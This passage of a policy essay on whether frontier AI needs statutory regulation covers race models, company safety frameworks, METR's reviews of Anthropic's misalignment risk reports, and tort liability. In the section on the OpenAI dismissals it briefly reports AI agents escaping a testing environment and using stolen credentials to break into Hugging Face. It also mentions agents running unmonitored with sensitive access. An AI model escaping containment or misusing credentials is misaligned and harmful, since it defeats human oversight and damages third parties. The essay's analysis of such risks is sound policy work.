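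A different reply is that some laws produce the evidence people are waiting for. Thierer wants policymakers to learn before they regulate, but much of the information they need is inside the companies. A pause on all new rules would also have delayed requirements to disclose test results and report incidents, so policymakers would have learned less during the pause.

Academics have debated this question under the name "evidence-based AI policy". In a 2025 article in *Science*, Rishi Bommasani and 19 colleagues argued that AI policy should rest on scientific evidence and should also speed up its production, for example by encouraging tests before release, making companies disclose more about safety and protecting outside researchers. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, also from 2025, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell were more suspicious of the phrase, noting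 that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had called for more evidence to delay regulation. They warned that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect dangers that are hard to study, and they listed 15 aims for laws that would help reveal risks.

The two groups are closer than their papers' titles suggest, since both want governments to require more information from developers now. They differ over who should bear the burden of proof for stronger measures. Casper and colleagues have a good point on this, because the companies control access to most of the evidence. Narayanan was one of Bommasani's co-authors, so one can think of AI as a normal technology and still favour compulsory disclosure. Only those who, like Thierer, would pause new AI rules in general have to reject compulsory disclosure.

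The last reply is that rules written after a disaster may be worse than ones written before it. Anthropic warned in 2024 that delay could lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that held back useful AI without preventing catastrophes. The improvised export controls of June 2026 suggest what such regulation might look like. Londono's complaint about panicking officials, made a few weeks earlier, therefore gives some support to legislating calmly in advance.

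But disasters have also led to good laws. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required drug companies to show that new medicines were safe before selling them, a rule that has lasted. A fairer reply is that laws passed after disasters vary in quality, and that an AI disaster might be much larger.

### A worked example with two dates

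An example with invented numbers shows when waiting is better than legislating now. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that there is a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster over ten years, an average expected loss of $100 million a year. A simple law available today would remove 5% of the risk and cost $2 million a year, for a net benefit of $3 million a year. After some years of learning, legislators could write a better law that removed 6% of the risk at the same cost, for a net benefit of $4 million a year.

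| Choice | Net benefit over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pass the simple law now and keep it | 10 × $3 million = $30 million |
| Pass nothing until the better law takes effect after two years | 8 × $4 million = $32 million |
| Pass nothing until the better law takes effect after three years | 7 × $4 million = $28 million |
| Pass the simple law now and replace it after two years | 2 × $3 million + 8 × $4 million = $38 million |

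Waiting two years is slightly better than keeping the simple law, and waiting three years is slightly worse. In general, let *B₁* be the yearly net benefit of the law available now, *B₂* that of the better law, *D* the delay in years and *T* the whole period. If the choice is between one law now and the other later, waiting pays only when

*(T − D) × (B₂ − B₁) > D × B₁*.

The left side is what the better design gains once it is in force. The right side is the harm the simple law would have prevented in the meantime, minus the burdens that law would have imposed.

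The comparison assumes that the better law is certain to pass. If it might not, a two-year wait beats the simple law only when the better law's chance of passing is above 94%. Passing the simple law and improving it later beats every other option in the table, so anyone who wants to wait needs a reason to think that the first law will be hard to change, or that it will use up the political will for a second.

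They can also argue that two years of learning might show that no law is needed. If the true chance of disaster is 0.1%, the simple law prevents only $500,000 of expected damage a year, for a net annual loss of $1.5 million. The total loss would be $3 million if the legislature repealed the law after two years, but $15 million over the decade if it never did.

If rapid progress in AI means that the danger starts small and grows quickly, a smaller share of the losses falls in the first two years. This favours waiting for the better law, provided the dates on which the laws would take effect are fixed. Rapid progress is a reason to start now mainly because legislators who wait until the danger is large will face a further delay while their law is written and comes into force.

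The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman built a mathematical model of a related choice in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, first circulated in 2023. Each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a more productive new one that may turn out to be disastrous. Society learns about the risk over time, but if the disaster comes, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. The model implies that society should adopt the technology gradually, and speed up as it grows more confident that the technology is safe. Surprisingly, it also implies that faster technical progress can be a reason for slower adoption if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power.

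These conclusions depend on mistakes being partly irreversible and on businesses ignoring some of the harm they do to others. The basic model also assumes that learning comes simply with time. If society instead learns mainly by using a technology, as Thierer believes, slow adoption means slow learning and the case for restraint is weaker. Acemoglu and Lensman were also studying how widely to use a technology, not whether to require developers to write safety plans, so their model supports caution about AI in general much more directly than it supports any statutory framework.

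### From disclosure to binding rules

In an October 2024 post, Anthropic urged governments to act within eighteen months, which meant by the end of April 2026. By then California's law had been in force for four months and the EU's duties had applied for eight, but Congress had not passed a comparable law.

The forecast behind the deadline has held up well for cyberattacks. Anthropic said in 2023 that frontier models might pose real risks in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons within two to three years. AISI's report on Claude Mythos Preview came out in the month that period ended, and the summer's break-ins followed soon after. For biological weapons, the public evidence is still indirect.

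In June 2026 Amodei argued that disclosure was no longer enough. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might become dangerous, but not what form the danger would take or how to test for it, so a detailed law would probably have imposed pointless work and missed the worst risks. Anthropic had therefore supported laws that required companies to disclose their safety practices and report incidents, hoping to use that information to design more precise rules later. Mythos Preview convinced him that it was time for those rules. He now compares frontier models to aircraft and wants outside testing to be compulsory and the government to be able to block a dangerous release.

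Amodei's plan resembles Thierer's learning period, except that companies have to disclose what they are doing while everyone is learning. The sequence is sensible, but events didn't quite follow it. When Amodei wrote, the only American disclosure law in force was five months old, and he relied chiefly on evidence of what his own company's model could do. Anthropic's and AISI's tests would probably have revealed that without a statute. The disclosure laws may still prove useful, but they contributed little to his change of mind.

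Amodei's reasoning also supports binding rules more strongly for some dangers than for others. It is now fairly clear what form the cyber risk takes and how to test for it. He says only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind", yet he wants binding tests for both. That might be too early by his 2024 standard. But he notes that biological attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and that the worst outcome could be far more severe. Both points make it more dangerous to wait for evidence as clear as the evidence on hacking.

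## Whether companies would manage the risks without a law

A law adds little if frontier developers would manage these dangers anyway. There are ordinary economic reasons to expect them to spend too little on safety, even though the people who run them don't want to cause a disaster and some have been warning about AI for years.

Most of the harm from a large cyberattack or an epidemic would fall on people who had never dealt with the developer. Economists call such harm an externality. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and prevents $100 million a year of expected damage, of which $10 million would have fallen on the developer through lost sales and a damaged reputation. Society gains a net $50 million a year, but the developer loses a net $40 million. A conscientious developer might pay anyway, but this is harder if it needs the same money for computing power to keep up with a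 rival.

### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies are competing for a lead worth $10 billion in profit. If they are equally careful, each has a 50% chance of getting it. If only one cuts its safety testing, it can release its model sooner, and its chance rises to 80%. Each company that cuts testing adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster. A disaster would cost each company $20 billion, whoever caused it, and everyone else $200 billion.

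| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A: $5 billion, B: $5 billion | A: $1 billion, B: $7 billion |
| **A cuts safety** | A: $7 billion, B: $1 billion | A: $3 billion, B: $3 billion |

If only A cuts, for example, it expects 80% of $10 billion minus 5% of $20 billion, or $7 billion. Whatever B does, A expects $2 billion more if it cuts, and the same is true for B. So both cut and expect $3 billion each, although each would have expected $5 billion if neither had cut. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Their cuts also expose everyone else to an extra expected loss of $20 billion.

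The result depends on the assumption that a company gains more from haste than it loses. Here cutting gains A an expected $3 billion by improving its chance of taking the lead, and costs it $1 billion in expected losses. Neither company would cut if a disaster would ruin its reputation so badly that it lost more than $60 billion. They also wouldn't cut if customers avoided the less careful company's product, so that cutting raised the chance of winning by only 5 percentage points. Legal liability could have the same effect by making the company pay for the harm to outsiders.

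Pressure from customers and concern for reputation probably prevent ordinary faults better than catastrophic ones. A bank will notice if a model makes arithmetic errors, but it can't easily tell whether the model would help a stranger make a weapon, and the stranger's victims may not be the developer's customers. The largest developers have far more than $60 billion to lose, which gives them a real reason to be careful, but a developer that expects to fail unless it catches up has much less to lose.

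Companies also play this game again with each new model. A company that cuts safety work first gains $2 billion once, but if its rival then cuts too, it loses $2 billion in every later round. So not cutting is more profitable if the company expects more than one later round and knows that its rival would notice a cut. This reason for restraint disappears if managers think the next model could decide the race permanently.

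### *Racing to the Precipice*

Companies might race even if they alone would suffer the harm. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which a disaster is the worst outcome for every team, including the one that causes it.

Each of *n* teams has some ability at building AI, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner builds a successful AI with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to a team, where *e* is the team's "enmity", or how much it minds losing, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

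Suppose first that nobody knows any team's ability, even their own. A team that trims its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by about *ε/μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s × e* to it, so the gain is *ε × s × e/μ*. The cost is *ε/n*, the extra risk of disaster multiplied by the chance that the team would have won anyway. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the cost, which gives

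*s = μ / (e × n)*,

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 and two teams, safety is one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. With two teams that mind losing only half as much, it is zero.

Enmity can come from good motives. If a company's managers think a rival would be reckless with powerful AI, they will strongly want to prevent its success, and in this model they will take more risks to do so. This may be the main reason managers' concern about safety is not enough to stop a race.

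In the model, the race also becomes more dangerous as teams know more about ability, which could count against laws that require disclosure. With two teams and *μ* and *e* both at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when the teams learn their own ability, and stays at 67% when they also learn each other's. But frontier developers would probably learn little new about ability from a disclosure law, because they can already compare their models on public benchmarks. They would learn more about one another's precautions, which the model does not cover and which they would need to know to hold each other to an agreement.

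Armstrong and colleagues assume one race, one winner and no time to negotiate. In practice, several developers have shared the market for years, so the exact percentages are not forecasts. Their suggestions for reducing the danger include building trust, merging teams and agreeing to take fewer risks than the race would otherwise lead to. A law is one way to enforce such an agreement on the companies it covers.

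### What companies have promised

If these models are roughly right, companies' promises should be weakest where keeping them would delay or restrict the companies most. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the written commitments of 12 companies. The team, from the non-profit SaferAI, used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% if it met the highest standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

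| Framework | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best existing practice on every criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

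G42, an Emirati company, came third overall with 24%, and Cohere came last with 8%. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which is some reason to doubt G42's ranking.

The low scores alone don't show that companies are careless. The standard comes from industries with decades of practice, and the evaluation covers only what companies wrote, so a company with good habits and a vague document would score badly.

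A company that copied the best existing promise on each criterion would score 54% (bottom row), three times the median, without inventing anything, which makes the low scores harder to excuse. The gap is widest in governance, where banks and nuclear plants have long had risk committees and internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues add that some of the best promises may be easy to make, because companies behind the frontier, which hold the top score on 16 criteria, face less pressure to carry them out.

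Some of the gaps fit the race argument well. All 12 companies scored below 25% on stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they would accept. Most left themselves discretion over whether to pause development, the commitment that would set a company back the most. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. The median score for protections against loss of control was 6%, but the better explanation for that gap may be that nobody yet knows what adequate protections would be.

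### Commitments that changed

Critics accuse Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind of weakening their commitments or leaving themselves a way out. The wording of the companies' policies largely supports this, though in most cases they openly changed a rule rather than breaking it.

The third version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, published in 2025, added a provision allowing the company to justify releasing a model partly by arguing that it added little to the risk from competitors' models. The company also made several thresholds vaguer. One had applied to models that substantially accelerated AI research, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate. The new version removed the figure and the dates. It also replaced the names of three internal safety bodies with "appropriate governance function".

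OpenAI's first framework included a team effort to identify new categories of risk, but Stelling and colleagues could not find this effort in the later version. The April 2025 version also said the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

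Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause. If a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the risk would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026, version 3 of the policy removed Anthropic's commitments to pause on its own.

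Anthropic explained that change at length, arguing mainly that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had argued in 2025 that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. Stelling and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind gave no clear justification for its revisions. It is therefore hard to tell whether the company had learned something or simply wanted more freedom.

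These are reasonable arguments. If a dangerous ability is already freely available, one company's restraint protects few people. A promise to stay careful as long as rivals do can help keep everyone careful, as in the repeated game above, but only if each company can see what the others are doing. And if several companies tie their standards to one another's, one careless release can lead them all to relax their rules. The clauses are also good evidence for premise 2, because in them the companies say that competition may lead them to accept lower standards.

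In the clearest case of a broken promise, xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the standard document reporting a model's test results. xAI had promised in its draft framework to share such results. Grok 4's results on cyber tests also exceeded the specific capability thresholds in the draft, and xAI removed those thresholds from the final version in August.

### Oversight by invitation

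Anthropic has invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI, to review its regular risk reports. In October 2026, METR assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models acting on aims their developer did not intend) was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

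A low rating that depends on the models' limited ability won't last if they keep improving. The review was also light, based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. To its credit, it did neither, but the public could read the criticism only because Anthropic allowed it.

The terms soon improved. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give six METR staff almost the same access as its own risk team, and that it could not veto publication of their risk analysis, though it could still remove confidential information (Akinai Kanehiro, 2026). According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how far AI was speeding up AI research there. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers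 go faster. That may well be a good reason, but competition then limits what the public can learn about safety even when a company is unusually willing to give outsiders access.

On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says the company has updated its threshold for automated research since its previous report. Anthropic can therefore change the threshold it sets, and it also decides whether its models have reached it.

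*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people, some of them have close social ties to AI companies' employees, and Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR. Gyges underrates what a candid evaluator can do without independent authority, since METR's reviews contain criticism that Anthropic's own report did not. But METR has no power to delay a release, or to stay if Anthropic asks it to leave. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority.

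### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's work with METR was part of a more bitter dispute. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

By the start of October, OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). OpenAI said that an investigation had established the violations, that the three had committed a "breach of trust", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety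 researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It did not say what they had shared or with whom.

Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to make sure AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers wrote in their letter that he removed sensitive details before sharing material, and he believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests. The researchers feared that the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

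OpenAI has not given enough detail for outsiders to judge between these accounts. Any company may dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and staff who work with an outside investigator can mishandle them too. But if Korbak's account is even partly right, OpenAI was deciding what its employees could tell the people investigating it. Other employees can't easily tell what they are allowed to share, so the safest response for them is to say less.

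### The defence of voluntary action

Companies have nevertheless done more than a simple race model would predict. Most of the 12 with safety frameworks published them though no law required it. Bengio and colleagues recorded that the three companies that added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025 did so purely as a precaution.

Companies have taken some safety steps voluntarily. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the incidents of summer 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside their companies, which METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

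Companies have also tried safety practices that no legislature had asked for. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is a full assessment of misalignment risk, published with an independent review by METR. It was practice for duties that Anthropic might later have under its own policy. When METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, the company was soon preparing a revised version, whereas a legislature would take much longer to correct a statute.

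Anthropic has also disclosed embarrassing problems that a company interested only in its image would have left out. Its August report revealed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for dangerous chemical and biological requests, according to a security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The problems listed in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* include agents that had run without monitoring or restrictions while they had access to sensitive resources.

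This is a good argument for letting companies work out the technical details, but a weaker one for having no law, because the record doesn't show what companies do without government pressure. Many wrote their frameworks to keep a promise made at a government summit in Seoul, and California was debating whether to require safety plans for most of the period. Since California's law took effect, it has been even harder to tell which good behaviour is voluntary.

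Voluntary efforts have also been uneven across companies. Stelling and colleagues found that six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not published the frameworks they promised at Seoul. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework. One developer that ignores the risks may be enough to cause a disaster, even when the industry average looks encouraging. An American law would not solve this problem for Chinese companies, but it could for xAI.

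Flexibility has a similar weakness. The freedom that let Anthropic improve its risk reports within months also let xAI delete its thresholds. More fundamentally, Cotra argues that companies rarely make standardised safety claims that anyone could verify, and that the science of measuring loss-of-control risk is too young to give conclusive answers. A law could help with the first problem by requiring companies to publish their evidence, but it couldn't supply the methods still needed to measure the risk.

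### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is a new test of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general, a change described in a November 2026 article by the law firm Arnold & Porter. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

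As of 5 December neither deadline had passed. The accord has an advantage over the Seoul commitments because its deadlines fall within weeks and its terms are ones that outsiders can check. It also includes the owner of xAI, which had one of the weaker records. But the December deadline is easy to meet, since several of these companies already employed safety researchers and Anthropic already had METR's staff on site. Any of the six that Illinois's law covers would have to start hiring an independent auditor by January 2028 anyway.

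The companies are also due to hire their auditors a month before the standards for internal controls are ready. The January standards will therefore be more informative, especially if they specify what an auditor may see, who chooses the auditor and whether the results will be public. If all six companies accept demanding standards and publish critical audits, premise 2 will look weaker, although a government that can use export controls against a company, as this one did in June, can press it without a statute. The accord will have the same main faults as the companies' own frameworks if the companies hire friendly auditors to check vague standards. It will face a harder test when an auditor's finding would delay a model that a rival is about to match, because a company could then leave the accord without breaking any law.

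## Whether existing law already does the job

Developers are already subject to many laws. If a developer's carelessness kills people, the victims' families can sue. Someone who uses a model to hack a bank or defraud a pensioner commits the same crime as someone who does it without one. Medicines, aviation and banking regulators keep their powers when the firms they supervise start using AI. Courts also apply old rules to new technology case by case, based on what happened, whereas a legislature has to guess what will go wrong.

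Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump administration, argued in *Be It Enacted* (Hyperdimensional, 2025) that the common law, the rules judges build up through their decisions, already makes AI developers accountable. Section 230 protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Ball points out in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, also in Hyperdimensional, that no such law protects software in general, so anyone harmed by software can in principle sue.

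Yet Ball, a prominent defender of the common law, accepts the minimal claim and has drafted a new statute. His *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* would make any developer that had spent $1 billion on AI research over three years publish a safety framework, including criteria for stopping training. In return, states could not impose several kinds of new rules on developers for three years. Ball thought there was enough evidence that frontier models could help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology to justify "modest policy action". The common law compensates people after they are harmed, and he wanted the public to know beforehand what developers were doing about the risk.

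Criminal law deters people who fear prison, but a state-backed hacker may never face trial, and someone planning a mass killing may not expect to survive it. It also does little to make a developer take precautions against other people's crimes. Sector regulators, such as banking supervisors, can tell the firms they oversee how to use a model, but the attacks of July 2026 came from models in testing, which no bank or hospital was using. The case for relying on existing law therefore depends mostly on tort law, the part of civil law that lets victims sue for compensation.

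### Suing a developer after a disaster

Suppose a small group uses a frontier model to plan the release of a pathogen, and 2,000 people die. The victims' families sue the developer for negligence. They must prove that it owed them a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused the deaths, and that they suffered a loss the law compensates.

Victims of a biological attack carried out with an AI model's help could probably establish that the developer owed them a duty of care. According to Lawfare, a company must take reasonable care to avoid physical harm to everyone its activities foreseeably endanger, including people who aren't its customers. The developer would reply that courts are often reluctant to hold one party responsible for another's crime. But it would struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable if its own safety framework listed biological weapons as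 a risk.

The duty is narrower when the loss is purely financial. This matters for cyberattacks, because many victims would lose money without suffering injury or property damage. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that courts should extend the duty to some economic losses, for example when a model does something that would be a serious wrong if a human did it.

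Breach is harder to prove. The families would have to identify a precaution that a reasonably careful developer would have taken, such as installing better filters. American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance of that harm. A jury would struggle to estimate any of these for a frontier model, and the developer's experts would say that users can get around even the best filters.

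Causation may be the biggest obstacle. The families must show that the attack would probably have failed without the model's help. Suppose the model raised the group's chance of success from 10% to 15%. Out of every 15 successful attacks, 10 would have succeeded anyway, so there is only a one-in-three chance that the model's help was necessary. On those figures the families would lose, even though the model made the disaster 50% more likely. A model has to more than double the attackers' chance of success before it is probably the cause. If the attackers ran a downloaded model on their own computers, there may also be no record of its output.

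Damages are the easiest part of a claim to prove, since deaths clearly count. At $10 million per death, the award for 2,000 deaths would be $20 billion, assuming the developer could pay it.

The families could also claim that the model was a defective product. Ramakrishnan thinks product liability is a poor fit for several ways a developer could cause a catastrophe, including securing a model's weights poorly, releasing the model openly or using it inside the company. In those cases the developer may not have sold a product, or the flaw may lie in the company's procedures.

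Courts have begun to hear lawsuits against AI companies, and several of the first concern people who killed themselves after talking to chatbots. These cases show that tort law applies to AI developers. But they are much easier to investigate than an epidemic would be, because each involves one victim, one company and often a transcript.

### Shavell's four tests

The threat of a lawsuit can make a company more careful even if the company isn't certain to lose in court. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) identified four factors that determine whether that threat works better than regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the people who cause harm can pay for it, whether anyone would sue them, and how much each system costs to run.

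Liability leaves decisions about precautions to the company, which is mostly an advantage because developers know far more than officials about their own models. But governments know more about some other things, such as classified weapons research and which groups are trying to get hold of a pathogen. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) considers this kind of case, in which only the company knows one part of the potential harm and only the regulator knows another. A company that underestimates the part known only to the regulator will take too little care, even if it expects to pay for all the harm it causes.

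Liability can cost less to run than regulation when harm is rare, but the saving is less certain for frontier AI. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, a 1994 book chapter, favours tort law for very unlikely events because a regulator needs a budget every year, while courts have no work until someone is hurt. There are so few frontier developers, however, that supervising them need not cost much, and one lawsuit with thousands of claimants can run for a decade.

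Liability is a weaker deterrent when injurers are unlikely to be sued. Shavell's examples of injurers who escape suit are mostly polluters, whose victims can't trace the harm to its source or have each lost too little to sue. Victims of an AI-assisted attack may never learn which model the hackers used, because hackers hide their tools. A disaster that killed thousands would attract lawyers and investigators, but a near miss would not, because nobody can sue for negligence without having suffered a loss. For example, the maintainer who refused malicious code from one of AISI's agents had no loss to sue over.

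The case for relying on tort law is weakest on the remaining test, whether the company could pay. Shavell concluded that society should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. He was thinking of industries whose hazards were better understood than those of frontier AI, but his reasons apply to it too.

### Companies that cannot pay

A company can't pay more in damages than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm and will treat the accident as if it cost only $30,000. Its larger example is a utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

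In Shavell's 1983 model, a company chooses how much to spend on care, *x*, to minimise

*x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*,

where *p(x)* is the chance of an accident, *q* is the chance that the company is sued, *h* is the harm and *y* is what the company owns. The last term means that it pays for the harm or hands over everything it has, whichever is less. Society would want it to minimise *x + p(x) × h*. The company has the right incentive only if victims always sue and it can afford to pay them in full.

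Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and halves a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster. It prevents $500 million of expected harm, so it is well worth buying. The table shows how much a company must be worth for the threat of lawsuits alone to make the safeguard a good investment. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under negligence, it pays only if it was careless, and here a court would find it careless if it went without the safeguard.

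| | Victims always win when the law is on their side | Victims win one time in four |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | More than $20 billion | More than $80 billion |
| Negligence | More than $10 billion | More than $40 billion |

Under strict liability, a $10 billion company would spend $100 million on the safeguard to cut its expected payout from $100 million to $50 million. Negligence works better because a careful company pays nothing, so the safeguard saves it the full $100 million. Shavell showed that this advantage is general. If victims win fewer than one in five cases, strict liability won't persuade even the richest company to buy this safeguard.

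The largest developers are worth far more than $20 billion. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, note that inability to pay damages is mainly a problem with small firms, although governments often regulate large, insured ones. It is therefore a better reason to regulate a struggling start-up than Google. But much of an AI company's value comes from investors' hope of future profits, and that value could vanish after a disaster, before the victims collected anything. An epidemic could also do trillions of dollars of damage, more than any developer could pay.

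### Insurance, strict liability and punitive damages

Insurance could in theory solve the problem, since the insurer would have the money to pay victims and a reason to inspect the developer. But a company that can't pay for a disaster has little reason to insure against one. Full cover for a 1% chance of a $100 billion loss would cost at least $1 billion. A company worth $10 billion would be spending $900 million of that on losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

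A government could make insurance compulsory. Shavell warns that insurance can make companies less careful if the insurer can't observe their precautions. An insurer can easily check that a factory has sprinklers, but checking that a developer's tests would reveal a dangerous model is much harder, as METR found even with Anthropic's cooperation. Insurers also have no history of AI catastrophes to base premiums on.

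*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) discusses the American nuclear industry's compulsory insurance as a precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, plant operators must buy private cover and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, but the Act caps what they have to pay. Operators also need licences and undergo constant inspection, so the government did not rely on insurance alone.

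Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, wants to strengthen tort law itself. He compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, activities so dangerous that the people responsible must pay for any harm even if they were careful. Treating AI the same way would spare the families in the example from proving a breach, though they would still have to prove causation. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, partly because it better accounts for a model's benefits to people other than its developer. A developer that had to pay for all the harm but kept only a small part of the benefit might hold back a model that would benefit society overall.

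Weil would also use punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, to make companies pay in advance for disasters they couldn't afford afterwards. If a model caused $100 million of damage in an incident that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming a $1 trillion catastrophe, a court could add $1 billion, the expected cost of that catastrophe. The developer could probably pay that, and other developers would take notice.

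This is a clever way around the judgment-proof problem, but a plaintiff would have to persuade a jury that the right figure was one in a thousand rather than one in a million. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the US Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. The scheme also depends on a smaller accident happening first, with a victim who can sue.

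Judges could adopt strict liability on their own, but compulsory insurance would need a statute. These are mostly proposals to improve the law, and they do little to support the view that existing law is good enough.

### How liability and a statute can work together

Ramakrishnan's most troubling objection to relying on lawsuits is that they may discourage developers from looking for danger. A company that tests its model and finds that it can help make a weapon has created evidence for a future plaintiff, while one that never runs the test can say it didn't know. Because society depends on these companies to discover the risks, Ramakrishnan calls liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse".

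A court could decide that failing to test was negligent, but it would first have to work out which tests a careful developer would have run. A statute that requires testing and disclosure makes ignorance a much weaker defence. Ramakrishnan wants to go further and have a government body or neutral experts make sure developers investigate properly.

A statute would also make negligence easier to judge. Courts often look at what an industry normally does, and Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards can help define reasonable care in AI. In the classic case, from 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tugs didn't carry radios, but the court still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

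The same reasoning could apply to developers. Published safety frameworks let a plaintiff's lawyer compare a company with its rivals, and Stelling and colleagues' comparison suggests that the lawyer could often point to a rival that had made a better promise. A company that broke its own published rules would be in an even worse position. In many American courts, breaking a safety law can also count as proof that a company breached its duty of care, if the law was meant to prevent that kind of harm.

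Companies may respond by promising less, since a vague framework is hard to violate and gives a plaintiff little to quote. Developers' lawyers would notice this quickly, and a statute that lets the company decide what its framework says, as California's does, gives them considerable freedom to keep it vague.

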